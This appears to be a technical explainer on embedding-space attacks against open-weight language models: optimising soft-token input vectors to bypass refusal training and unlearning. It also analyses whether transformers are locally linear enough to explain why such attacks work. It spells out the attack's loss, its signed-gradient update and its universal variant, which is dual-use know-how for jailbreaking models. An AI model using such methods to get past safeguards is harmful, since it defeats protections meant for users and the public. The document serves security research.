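# Local linearity and the vulnerability of open-weight language models to embedding-space attacks

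## What is an embedding-space attack, and who can carry one out?

An embedding-space attack is a way of making a language model produce output that its developers trained it to withhold. A language model first converts each piece of its input text into a vector called an embedding. The attacker optimises these vectors directly, whereas most attacks on language models search for a wording that gets around the training. The model's weights (the billions of numbers set by training) stay unchanged, but the attacker needs a copy of them. The attack therefore mainly concerns open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run.

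Embedding-space attacks easily defeat refusals and recover supposedly deleted facts. It is less clear why they work so easily. One explanation is that a model responds almost linearly to small changes in its input, a property called local linearity. When a function is nearly linear, its slope at the starting point approximately predicts how it changes some distance away, and anyone who has the model's weights can compute that slope. Testing this explanation requires knowing exactly what the attacker changes and what quantity the attacker tries to minimize.

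### From a request to a reply

When someone types "How long should I boil an egg?" into a chat program, the program adds markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses each number to look up a row in a learned table. That row, often several thousand numbers long, is the token's embedding. The rest of the model works the same way whether or not an embedding came from the table. According to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a manual page for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, a model can also process embeddings that match no token in its vocabulary.

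After the embedding look-up, each token position has a vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them. Later positions draw on earlier ones, so the vector at the last position comes to reflect the whole request. The model converts that vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then picks a next token, appends it and runs the model again. A person using a chat window can change only the text, while a person with the weights can also change the vectors just after the look-up or between any two layers, or change the weights themselves.

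No separate step in this chain checks for harmful requests. A model declines them because refusal training, a form of fine-tuning, has made a refusal the likely reply. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which developers tune the model on tasks phrased as instructions, then use reinforcement learning to encourage outputs that human raters prefer and discourage the ones they dislike.

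Unlearning is more ambitious and aims to stop a trained model from revealing chosen knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama model. The training used one set of papers to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and a second set of ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities. Refusal training and unlearning both make certain outputs improbable, but the model may still be able to produce them.

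Training and embedding-space attacks both use a loss and its gradient. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to write a given text. It is close to zero when the model is nearly certain to write that text, and it grows as the text becomes less likely. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number that can be adjusted. Developers keep the training text fixed and move the weights against the gradient, whereas an embedding-space attacker uses the same software to move the input vectors while leaving the weights unchanged.

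Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can therefore run it on their own hardware and calculate the gradient exactly. Someone without the weights has to estimate the gradient from many queries, which *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes as inefficient.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) proposed the attack in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a paper mostly about faulty tests of defences. They wrote that other researchers had passed over it in favour of attacks that transfer to closed models, which usually accept only text. They argued that someone who wants to spread misinformation or obtain hazardous instructions doesn't need a closed model. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) devoted a full paper to the attack and extended it to models that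 had undergone unlearning.

In the 2024 version the attacker leaves the request alone and appends extra vectors to it. Write $x$ for the request, $E(x)$ for its embeddings, $e$ for the block of added vectors, and $\|$ for joining the two end to end. $F$ is the model with its weights fixed, $y$ is the reply the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{e}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(E(x)\,\|\,e),\,y\big).$$

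For a target of $m$ tokens, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_j \mid E(x),\, e,\, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each target token after seeing the request, the added vectors and the earlier part of the target. Each vector in $e$ is a soft token, meaning an optimised input vector that need not match any word.

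The target $y$ is only the opening of a reply, a phrase that agrees to help and restates the request. Carlini and colleagues had explained why in their work on text and image attacks. A harmful answer has no single correct wording, and scoring a long one would mean generating it token by token and then computing gradients through every step. A short fixed opening needs only one pass through the model, and it is usually enough because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. However, a low loss shows only that the model is likely to produce the opening. Schwinn and colleagues did not test whether targeting an affirmative opening makes the model invent more of what follows.

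To lower the loss, the attacker starts from some initial vectors and repeats the update

$$e^{t+1} = e^{t} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_{e}\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(E(x)\,\|\,e^{t}),\,y\big)\Big).$$

Here $e^{t}$ is the block of added vectors after $t$ steps, and $\nabla_{e}\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those vectors. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with $+1$, $-1$ or $0$, so every number with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size $\alpha$, regardless of the gradient's size. The minus sign makes each number move in the direction that lowers the loss. All the added vectors change together at every step, whereas attacks that search over words had typically changed tokens one at a time. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent and several variants, and chose the signed version because it was the most stable.

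The 2023 formula differs from the 2024 one in two ways. It adds the perturbation to embeddings already in the prompt instead of appending new vectors, and it has a plus sign before the step instead of a minus sign. The minus sign is consistent with the stated aim of minimising the loss, which a plus sign, taken literally, would raise. Schwinn and colleagues explained in their February 2024 preprint that they append vectors because changing the instruction's own embeddings risks overfitting the attack and reducing the quality of the text.

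Neither version limits how far the vectors may move, since Schwinn and colleagues wanted the worst output a model could give. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) instead requires the attacker to keep the prompt's perturbed embeddings within a ball of fixed radius $\epsilon$ around the originals. Local linearity is a claim about small changes to an input, so it applies directly to this bounded attack when $\epsilon$ is small. It applies to the unbounded attack only if the vectors happen to stay close to where they began, or if the linear approximation holds again at each new point along the way.

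An individual attack solves the problem above for one request, and the attacker has to solve it afresh for the next. A universal attack looks for a single block of vectors that works across $N$ requests $x_1,\dots,x_N$, each with its own target $y_i$:

$$\min_{e}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(E(x_i)\,\|\,e),\,y_i\big).$$

The attacker can save that block and attach it to requests that weren't used to fit it. Universal attacks are also better evidence of what knowledge a model contains, because vectors fitted to one question might force a particular answer whether or not the model had the relevant knowledge. Che and colleagues used only universal attacks for this reason.

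### What the attacker may change

Access to embeddings is one of four kinds of access, and results for one kind do not automatically hold for another.

| Access | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Reach of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | The text of the request | Any interface that takes text | That request, though the same text may work on other models |
| Embeddings | Input vectors after the look-up | The weights, to compute gradients, and a way to feed in vectors | Requests to which the attacker attaches the vectors |
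| Hidden activations | The residual stream between layers | Control of the program while it runs | Runs in which the attacker intervenes |
| Weights | The trained parameters | A copy of the model, or a service that fine-tunes it | Every later request |

Every text prompt corresponds to a sequence of embeddings, so an attacker who can set the embeddings directly can do everything a prompt writer can do and much more. An attacker who controls all the activations can do more still, because the embeddings are only the residual stream before the first layer. Changing the weights is different because it alters the model for everyone who later uses that copy, whereas an embedding attack affects the model only while the added vectors are present.

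Researchers classify embedding attacks differently. Che and colleagues count them as "model tampering" alongside fine-tuning, even though embedding attacks never change the weights. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also uses tampering as the umbrella term, but separates attacks on internal representations from attacks on weights in its tests of 21 open-weight models. A claim about tamper resistance can therefore refer to quite different attackers.

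### What a text interface keeps out

Users cannot directly control embeddings through a service that accepts only text. The tokeniser turns whatever they type into vocabulary numbers, and the look-up returns the corresponding rows of the embedding table. The table has a finite number of rows, and an optimised vector almost never matches one of them. Schwinn and colleagues tried rounding each soft token to its nearest word, but the resulting text was ineffective. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) offers a reason, at least for modest perturbations. It reports that mapping perturbed embeddings back to the closest tokens recovered the original ones, so converting them to text would have erased the perturbation. An attacker can still use an embedding attack indirectly. Schwinn and colleagues used a model under embedding attack to write jailbreak prompts in ordinary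 language.

Soft tokens fitted on one model also tend to fail on others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fitted them on one open model, applied them to others whose vectors had the same number of dimensions, and found them overwhelmingly ineffective. They explain this with two idealised networks that give identical answers to every input but represent inputs in coordinates rotated at random relative to each other. The perturbation that most harms the first network has, on average, no effect on the second. The typical size of the effect, in either direction, is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, where $H$ is the number of dimensions, or roughly one eightieth for 4,096 dimensions. Real models are not random rotations of one another, and Gupta and colleagues did find transfer where two models' representations were closely aligned.

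Some servers accept embedding vectors as input by design. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* recommends the feature for caching and for keeping sensitive text off the server. In vLLM, the operator must switch it on, and the manual advises doing so only for "trusted users" because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program. The warning does not mention refusals.

Retrieval systems fetch documents to help a model answer. They usually use embeddings to find a passage and then give it to the model as text, so an outsider who plants a document controls only its words. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), a study of attacks on the search step, assumes this kind of attacker. Newer designs give the model vectors instead of text. *REFRAG* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compresses each chunk of a document into a vector that replaces the chunk's tokens in the model's input, which greatly shortens the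 wait for a reply. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses one set of stored vectors for both searching and answering. An outsider who contributes only text to such a system can still supply only vectors that its encoder produces, but someone who can write to the vector store isn't limited to those vectors and is close to the position of an embedding-space attacker.

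Vectors from an encoder can weaken refusals even when nobody is attacking. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) compressed whole requests into vectors with encoders trained to preserve meaning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused about 96% of harmful test requests as text and about 37% in compressed form. With a different encoder, Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate fell only from 97% to 86%. The compressed requests no longer activated the residual-stream direction associated with refusal in Llama-2, yet the model still refused most of them, so this direction cannot be the whole mechanism. The test is harsher than ordinary retrieval, where the user's question stays in text and only the documents become vectors.

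Attackers can also reach the embedding space through images. In the open models that Carlini and colleagues describe, a vision encoder turns a picture into an image embedding, and a projection turns that into token embeddings for the language model. Pixel values can change in very small steps, so an attacker who has the weights can use gradients through the projection and the encoder to adjust the picture. The attacker can reach only the embeddings that some picture can produce, but the picture is an ordinary file that a public interface will accept. The attacker may not need the whole model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes full access to the vision encoder, and its attack makes models misdescribe what a picture shows. Pictures optimized against one model used to have little effect on others, as is the case with soft tokens, but *Toward Universal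 and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that transfers better.

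## What does it mean to call a language model locally linear?

Researchers use the word "linear" for at least three properties of neural networks, and only Taylor linearity would help explain why embedding-space attacks work. Taylor linearity means that a small change in the input produces an almost proportional change in the output. A pointwise linear rewriting is a set of matrices that reproduces a model's output exactly at one input. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model stores concepts as directions in the space of its internal vectors. A model can have the last two properties even if its response to small input changes is strongly curved.

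### Taylor linearity

Let $f$ be the map from a model's input vectors to some output, $x$ the vectors for a particular prompt, and $\delta$ a small change to them. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of first derivatives, so its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output number $i$ changes as input number $j$ changes. The linear prediction is

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,\delta.$$

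Every differentiable function obeys this if $\delta$ is small enough. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) write the guarantee for a step of length $\eta$ in a direction $u$ as

$$f(x+\eta u)-f(x)=\eta\,J(x)\,u+o(\eta),$$

where $o(\eta)$ is an error that vanishes faster than $\eta$. A violently curved function passes this test as easily as a nearly straight one. Calling a model locally linear therefore has little content without a distance $r$ and a tolerance $\tau$, for example

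$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-J(x)\,\delta\|\le\tau\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|\quad\text{for every }\|\delta\|\le r.$$

The departure scale is the smallest perturbation at which the prediction is off by more than the tolerance. Szymkowiak and colleagues check the size and the direction of the response separately, and their departure scale is the smallest $\eta$ at which either check fails. At a tolerance of 10%, the size check fails when the response's mean squared length is less than 0.9 times or more than 1.11 times the predicted value. The direction check fails when the average cosine between response and prediction drops below 0.9. They average over directions, so the prediction may fail sooner in some directions. In the image encoders they measured, the departure typically came at changes smaller than the rounding error of an ordinary image file.

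The departure scale depends on how fast the Jacobian changes compared with how large it is. If the Jacobian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, the error after a step of length $\eta$ is at most $\tfrac12 M\eta^2$. The predicted change has size $\eta\|J(x)u\|$, so the relative error is at most $M\eta/(2\|J(x)u\|)$.

Whether a model is locally linear also depends on which output is measured. An embedding-space attacker lowers a loss, and that loss would be curved near the point where the attack succeeds even if the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities were perfectly linear. Suppose a model chooses between the attacker's target token and one alternative, and the target's raw score leads by $z$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. While the target is far behind, the loss falls by almost exactly one for each unit increase in $z$. At $z=0$ the loss is 0.69 and the slope is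 $-0.5$, so the linear prediction for $z=2$ is $-0.31$. This loss can't be negative, and its true value is 0.13.

### Which parts of a transformer bend the map

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Most of the parameters are in matrices that multiply vectors, which is a linear operation. The nonlinearity comes from normalisation, gating and the attention weights.

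Normalisation rescales each vector to a standard size before a block uses it. The version in Llama models divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Scaling the vector up or down leaves the result unchanged, so the derivative along the vector is zero. At right angles to the vector, the derivative is one divided by the root mean square, so the same small change affects the output more when the vector is short.

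The feed-forward block computes two linear transforms of the same vector and passes one of them through a nonlinear function. The result acts as a gate, multiplying each number in the other transform. A common choice for the nonlinear function is Swish, defined as $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Both factors in the product depend on the input, so the product isn't linear.

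Attention produces a weighted average. The model scores pairs of positions by a dot product of their transformed vectors, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The average would be linear in the vectors if the weights stayed fixed, but changing a vector also changes the weights.

A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, so a network of ReLU units and matrices is made of linear pieces. The linear prediction is exact as long as no unit switches on or off. Softmax, Swish and normalisation are smooth nonlinear functions, so a transformer that uses them generally has no such linear pieces.

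### Golden's detached Jacobian

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write a transformer's output as an exact linear function of its input, one prompt at a time. The method relies on normalisation, gating and attention all having the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input $x$.

The procedure starts with an ordinary run of the model on a prompt $x^*$. Golden then freezes the input-dependent factors at the values they took in that run. In normalisation, the divisor becomes a constant:

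$$\mathrm{norm}(x)=\frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}}\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x^*)}}.$$

In the feed-forward block the output of the gate becomes a constant, and in the attention block the softmax weights do. The weights of the model stay as they were, and so does its output. Only the calculation of derivatives changes, because the software now treats the frozen factors as fixed numbers. Differentiating this version gives the detached Jacobian $J^+$, which contains one matrix for each input token. For Llama 3.2 3B each matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results gives

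$$y^*=\sum_{i=0}^{k}J_i^+(x^*)\,x_i^*,$$

where $y^*$ is the vector from which the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

Golden applied the method to Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models. The largest was a compressed version of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The relative error was about $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic and $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. In the journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden reduced the error to below $10^{-13}$ with 64-bit arithmetic. Since the error shrinks as the precision increases, it is probably just rounding, as the algebra implies.

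The matrices also have very low rank, meaning that a few input directions account for nearly all of their output. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. (A singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches one of its principal directions.) A stable rank of 1 means that the matrix responds to only one input direction. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden also translated the leading directions into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", these included "bridge", "highway" and "exit". These results may well help researchers find which parts of a prompt drive a prediction.

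They are much less informative about perturbations. By the product rule, the true response of $f(x)=A(x)\,x$ to a small change $\delta$ is

$$J(x^*)\,\delta=A(x^*)\,\delta+\big(DA(x^*)[\delta]\big)\,x^*,$$

where $DA(x^*)[\delta]$ is the rate at which the matrix $A$ changes as the input moves along $\delta$. The detached Jacobian keeps the first term and drops the second, which contains every shift in attention, gating and scaling that the perturbation causes. An attacker who changes the embeddings gets both terms. The low rank of $J^+$ therefore doesn't show that the ordinary Jacobian has low rank, nor that an attacker has only a few useful directions.

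A matrix that reproduces a function's output exactly at a single input is also easy to construct. If the function's value at a nonzero $x^*$ is $y^*$, the matrix $y^*x^{*\top}/\|x^*\|^2$ maps $x^*$ exactly to $y^*$ and has rank at most one, however the function behaves elsewhere. Golden's matrices are more interesting because they come from the model's own operations, but their exactness does not limit how sharply the model's function can curve around the input.

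Golden multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the input and got a vector nowhere near the model's output. The two match for functions whose output doubles whenever the input doubles, so Golden used the mismatch to show that transformers aren't such functions. The mismatch isn't evidence against Taylor linearity, because the Taylor prediction includes a constant term, $f(x^*)$, which makes it agree with the model at $x^*$ by construction, and the test doesn't measure how well the ordinary Jacobian predicts small changes from there.

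Golden cautioned that the match holds at the input "and not in the local neighborhood", and that a short distance away the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different". The journal version drops "locally linear" from the title and describes the models as "pointwise" linear. Embedding-space attackers work almost entirely with vectors that stand for no word in the vocabulary. Golden saw no obvious need to explore such vectors, which is reasonable for interpreting ordinary text.

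### A worked example with Swish

The gap between an exact rewriting and a good local approximation is already visible in Swish. At $x=2$ the sigmoid is 0.881, so the function's value is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid gives the straight line $0.881x$, which passes through the correct value at $x=2$. The true derivative is

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(2)+2\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(2)\,\big(1-\mathrm{sigmoid}(2)\big)=0.881+0.210=1.091.$$

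The extra 0.210 comes from the opening of the gate as $x$ grows, and the frozen version leaves it out.

| $x$ | Swish | Taylor line from $x=2$ | Frozen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.762 | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| 2.1 | 1.8709 | 1.8707 | 1.850 |
| 2.5 | 2.310 | 2.307 | 2.202 |

The function rises by 0.549 between 2 and 2.5. The Taylor line misses about 0.6% of that rise, and the frozen version misses about 20%. Taking a smaller step barely changes the frozen version's relative error, because its slope is wrong. When the step shrinks fivefold, from 0.5 to 0.1, its error also shrinks about fivefold and is still roughly a fifth of the change in the function. The Taylor line's error shrinks fifteenfold.

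The Taylor line is accurate here partly because Swish is unusually straight near 2. Starting from $x=0$, the same step of 0.5 takes the function to 0.311, but the Taylor line reaches only 0.25. The frozen version also gives 0.25, because the term it omits is zero at $x=0$. The accuracy of a linear prediction depends on the starting point even for a function of a single number, so a result for one prompt may not hold for another.

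### Does attention have a maximum slope?

A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most $K$ times that amount. The smallest such $K$ is the Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant for attention would limit how much a perturbation of a given size could change the output, so several groups have tried to find one.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs are unbounded. For example, suppose three tokens are the single numbers $0$, $s$ and $-s$, and the score for each pair is the product of their values. The token at zero gives equal weight to all three, so its output is their average, which is zero. If that token moves slightly towards $s$, it gives more weight to $s$, and its output changes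 at a rate of $(2s^2+1)/3$. This rate is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$, and it grows without limit as $s$ increases. In the general proof, the rate grows with the variance of the other tokens.

This steep slope holds only over a short distance. With $s=10$, the linear prediction is that moving the middle token by 0.5 raises the output by 33.5. The output actually rises by 9.9, because it is an average and can't exceed the largest value being averaged. In this example, the linear prediction fails over the shortest distance where the attention block is most sensitive.

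Kim and colleagues note that a Lipschitz constant exists when the inputs are bounded, but it depends on the bound. They also designed a version of attention, based on distances instead of dot products, that has a constant for inputs of any size. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) doesn't treat the need for a bound as a serious restriction, since a model has finitely many possible token inputs. That reasoning doesn't cover soft tokens, which are vectors an attacker can make as large as they like.

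Normalisation provides a better reason for a bound. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, point out that the vectors entering an attention block have already passed through normalisation, so they lie within a radius $R$ that depends only on the normalisation layer's parameters. A huge soft token comes out at the standard size. Text generators use masked attention, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. For $n$ tokens within radius $R$, the Lipschitz constant of one masked attention head is at most

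$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(n+1)+n},$$

where $A$ combines the matrices that produce the scores, $V$ is the matrix that transforms the vectors before averaging, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. The bound grows roughly as the square root of the length of the text. It applies to attention alone, and the normalisation layer in front of it can still be steep for short vectors.

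Castin and colleagues tested two models on real text. In BERT, with passages of up to 100 tokens, the local slope grew more slowly, roughly as $n^{1/4}$. In GPT-2 it could grow faster than the square root of $n$, apparently because the normalised vectors were larger in longer passages. Both models date from before 2020 and are very small by present standards, so the exponents may not hold for current models.

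A newer bound also takes the attention weights into account. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derived

$$\|J\|\le\|V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i\big\|\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^{\top}\big\|\Big),$$

where $X$ holds the input vectors, $P$ the attention weights and $p_i$ the weights for position $i$. The last factor reaches its maximum of one half when two tokens share the attention equally. It falls to about 0.02 when one token has 99% of the attention and another has 1%, and it is also small when many tokens share the attention evenly. The researchers checked the bound on vision transformers. If it is similarly tight in language models, a small change to an embedding could matter most in attention heads whose weights are nearly balanced between two tokens.

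The accepted position is still that dot-product attention is locally but not globally Lipschitz, as the systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it. Local bounds for single blocks also provide little information about a whole model, because the standard way to combine them is to multiply them. If each of 32 layers could at most double a perturbation, the combined bound would be a factor of about 4.3 billion.

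A guarantee of Taylor linearity needs a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes, the quantity $M$ above. The attention results limit only how large the Jacobian can be, and even a tight limit on its size would not show whether a model is locally linear. For example, the function $1000x$ is perfectly straight although it is steep, and the absolute value of $x$ has a sharp corner at zero although its slope never exceeds 1.

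### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is about how a model arranges information internally. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Elhage and colleagues with popularising the term in 2022, through the claim that networks "represent input features as directions in activation space". A feature can be any property of the input that researchers try to measure or manipulate, such as whether a review is favourable. If the hypothesis holds for that feature, the model's activations for favourable and unfavourable reviews differ by roughly the same vector whatever the product.

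The linear representation hypothesis has several versions, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes three cases. In the first, a flat boundary separates examples with a feature from those without it. In the second, the feature has a consistent direction. In the third, adding the vectors for simple concepts gives the vector for a compound one. A flat boundary can exist without a direction that researchers could use to change the feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to read them out linearly. A stricter definition, from Park and colleagues and restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), includes the condition that moving along one concept's direction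 leaves the probabilities of unrelated attributes unchanged.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which single vectors predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and adding those vectors changes the model's behavior. It concludes that directions can approximate some interpretable features, but that linearity fails in many other cases and that the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, is "almost certainly false".

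Even the strong claim would not imply Taylor linearity. A network could take one number $x$ and store a feature along a fixed direction, as the hypothesis requires, with strength $\mathrm{sigmoid}(100x)$. At $x=0$ the strength is 0.5 and the slope is 25, so the linear prediction for $x=0.1$ is 3, although the sigmoid never exceeds 1. Taylor linearity does not imply the strong claim either. A network that copies two numbers to its output is linear at every distance, but no direction in its output represents whether the two numbers have the same sign.

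Steering experiments, in which researchers add a feature's vector to the residual stream, are more relevant because they change the model's internal state and measure the effect. The same review reports that some features respond monotonically over a useful range, meaning that adding more of the vector has a larger effect. This doesn't show that the response is linear, since a curved response can also be monotonic. Researchers also usually add the vector partway through the network, whereas a change to an embedding passes through every layer.

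The security argument therefore depends on Taylor linearity, which neither Golden's exact matrices nor the discovery of concept directions establishes. The linear approximation must predict how the attacker's loss changes with the embeddings the attacker controls. It must hold in the direction the attacker moves, which may be much more sensitive than a random one. If the attacker computes the gradient once and takes a single large step, the approximation must hold over the whole perturbation, but if the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, as Schwinn and colleagues do, it needs to hold only from one step to the next.

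## Why would linearity make a model easy to attack?

The linear explanation comes from research on image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks fail on them because the networks are too linear, whereas early speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. Their argument relies on the input having many adjustable numbers, which isn't particular to images. A single soft token often has several thousand.

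### Many small changes that add up

Consider a linear score $w^{\top}x$ with $n$ inputs, and an attacker who may change each input by at most $\epsilon$. The score changes by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$, so the biggest possible increase is

$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total grows with $n$.

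A network has no single weight vector, so the attacker uses the gradient $g$ of the loss at the current input. The step $\delta=-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ should then lower the loss by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. Each update in the attack by Schwinn and colleagues takes this step to lower the loss on a chosen target. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with the opposite sign, to raise the loss on the correct label, and called it the fast gradient sign method.

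Suppose the attacker instead picks each sign by tossing a coin. About half the terms raise the loss and half lower it, so the average change is zero. A single random step typically changes the loss by about $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. When all the gradient entries are equally large, this is $\sqrt n$ times smaller than the effect of the signed step. The table gives the result for gradient entries of size 0.01 and $\epsilon=0.005$.

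| Vectors the attacker controls | Coordinates | Drop from the signed step | Typical change from random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 0.205 | 0.003 | 64 |
| 20 | 81,920 | 4.10 | 0.014 | 286 |

The loss is a negative log probability, so a drop of 0.205 makes the target text about 1.2 times as likely, and a drop of 4.10 makes it about 60 times as likely. A step with random signs over all twenty vectors has the same length as the signed step, but it typically changes the probability by about 1.4%.

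These figures assume that the gradient is spread evenly over the coordinates. If its entries follow a bell curve, the ratio for one vector falls from 64 to about 51. If only one coordinate of the gradient is nonzero, a step with random signs has as large an effect as the signed step, but in the wrong direction half the time. An attacker limited by the total length of the step does better to move straight along the gradient, which has about $\sqrt n$ times the effect of moving in a random direction, however the gradient is spread.

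The figures also assume that the gradient entries keep their size when the attacker adds more vectors. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) criticises the original argument on this point. Developers usually give a layer smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, so that its output stays at a standard size. A typical gradient entry then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the effect of the signed step grows like $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$. If this held for soft tokens, the entries for twenty vectors would be about 0.0022 and the drop would be 0.92 instead of 4.10. The paper proves the $\sqrt n$ growth for a wide class of untrained networks. In its experiments, this growth persisted after training, but weakened and eventually vanished as regularisation increased.

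The comparison with random noise also holds for some nonlinear classifiers. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt n$ times as long as the shortest one that changes a classifier's answer, provided the boundary between the two answers is not too curved. Deep image classifiers matched this estimate closely. They also showed that an attacker who searches optimally within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the shortest one, so restricting the attacker to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions makes the perturbation only ten times longer. An attacker who reaches the embedding space through pictures is restricted in a similar way, although the embeddings that pictures can produce are not a random subspace.

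### The evidence from a single step

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the signed step on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the digits wrong and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. A network trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got 86.2% of the attacked digits wrong. On larger photographs, a change of 0.007 per pixel was enough to alter a well-known classifier's answer.

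These error rates show that the gradient at the original picture was still a useful guide some distance away. They don't show that the loss changed by the predicted amount over a step as large as a quarter of the full pixel range. Goodfellow and colleagues tested linearity more directly by plotting one network's raw scores as they moved a single picture along the signed direction. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes.

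Goodfellow and colleagues thought the linearity was a side effect of making networks trainable. Designers choose components that behave almost linearly because gradient descent works well on them, and an attacker can use the same gradients. For contrast, they tested a network of radial basis units, each of which responds only near one point in the input space. It got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%. Such networks generalise poorly, and they could not train deep versions that both resisted attack and fitted the data well.

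The linear view was also meant to explain why an adversarial picture made for one classifier often fools another. Networks trained on the same data would all resemble the same linear classifier, with similar weights on the same pixels. Most soft tokens fail to transfer between language models, but this doesn't count against the linear view, because language models don't share input coordinates the way image classifiers share pixels.

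### Random networks

Mathematicians have proved that one gradient step fools many networks whose weights are random. The reason is easiest to see in a random linear function. Suppose the input $x$ has length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is its number of dimensions, and each weight is drawn at random with variance $1/d$. The $d$ terms of the score $w^{\top}x$ have random signs and largely cancel, so the score is typically about 1 in size. The gradient is $w$, whose length is also about 1. Moving $x$ one unit along or against the gradient, whichever shrinks the score, is therefore usually enough to bring the score to zero, and a slightly longer move changes its sign. With 4,096 dimensions, one unit is one sixty-fourth of the input's length.

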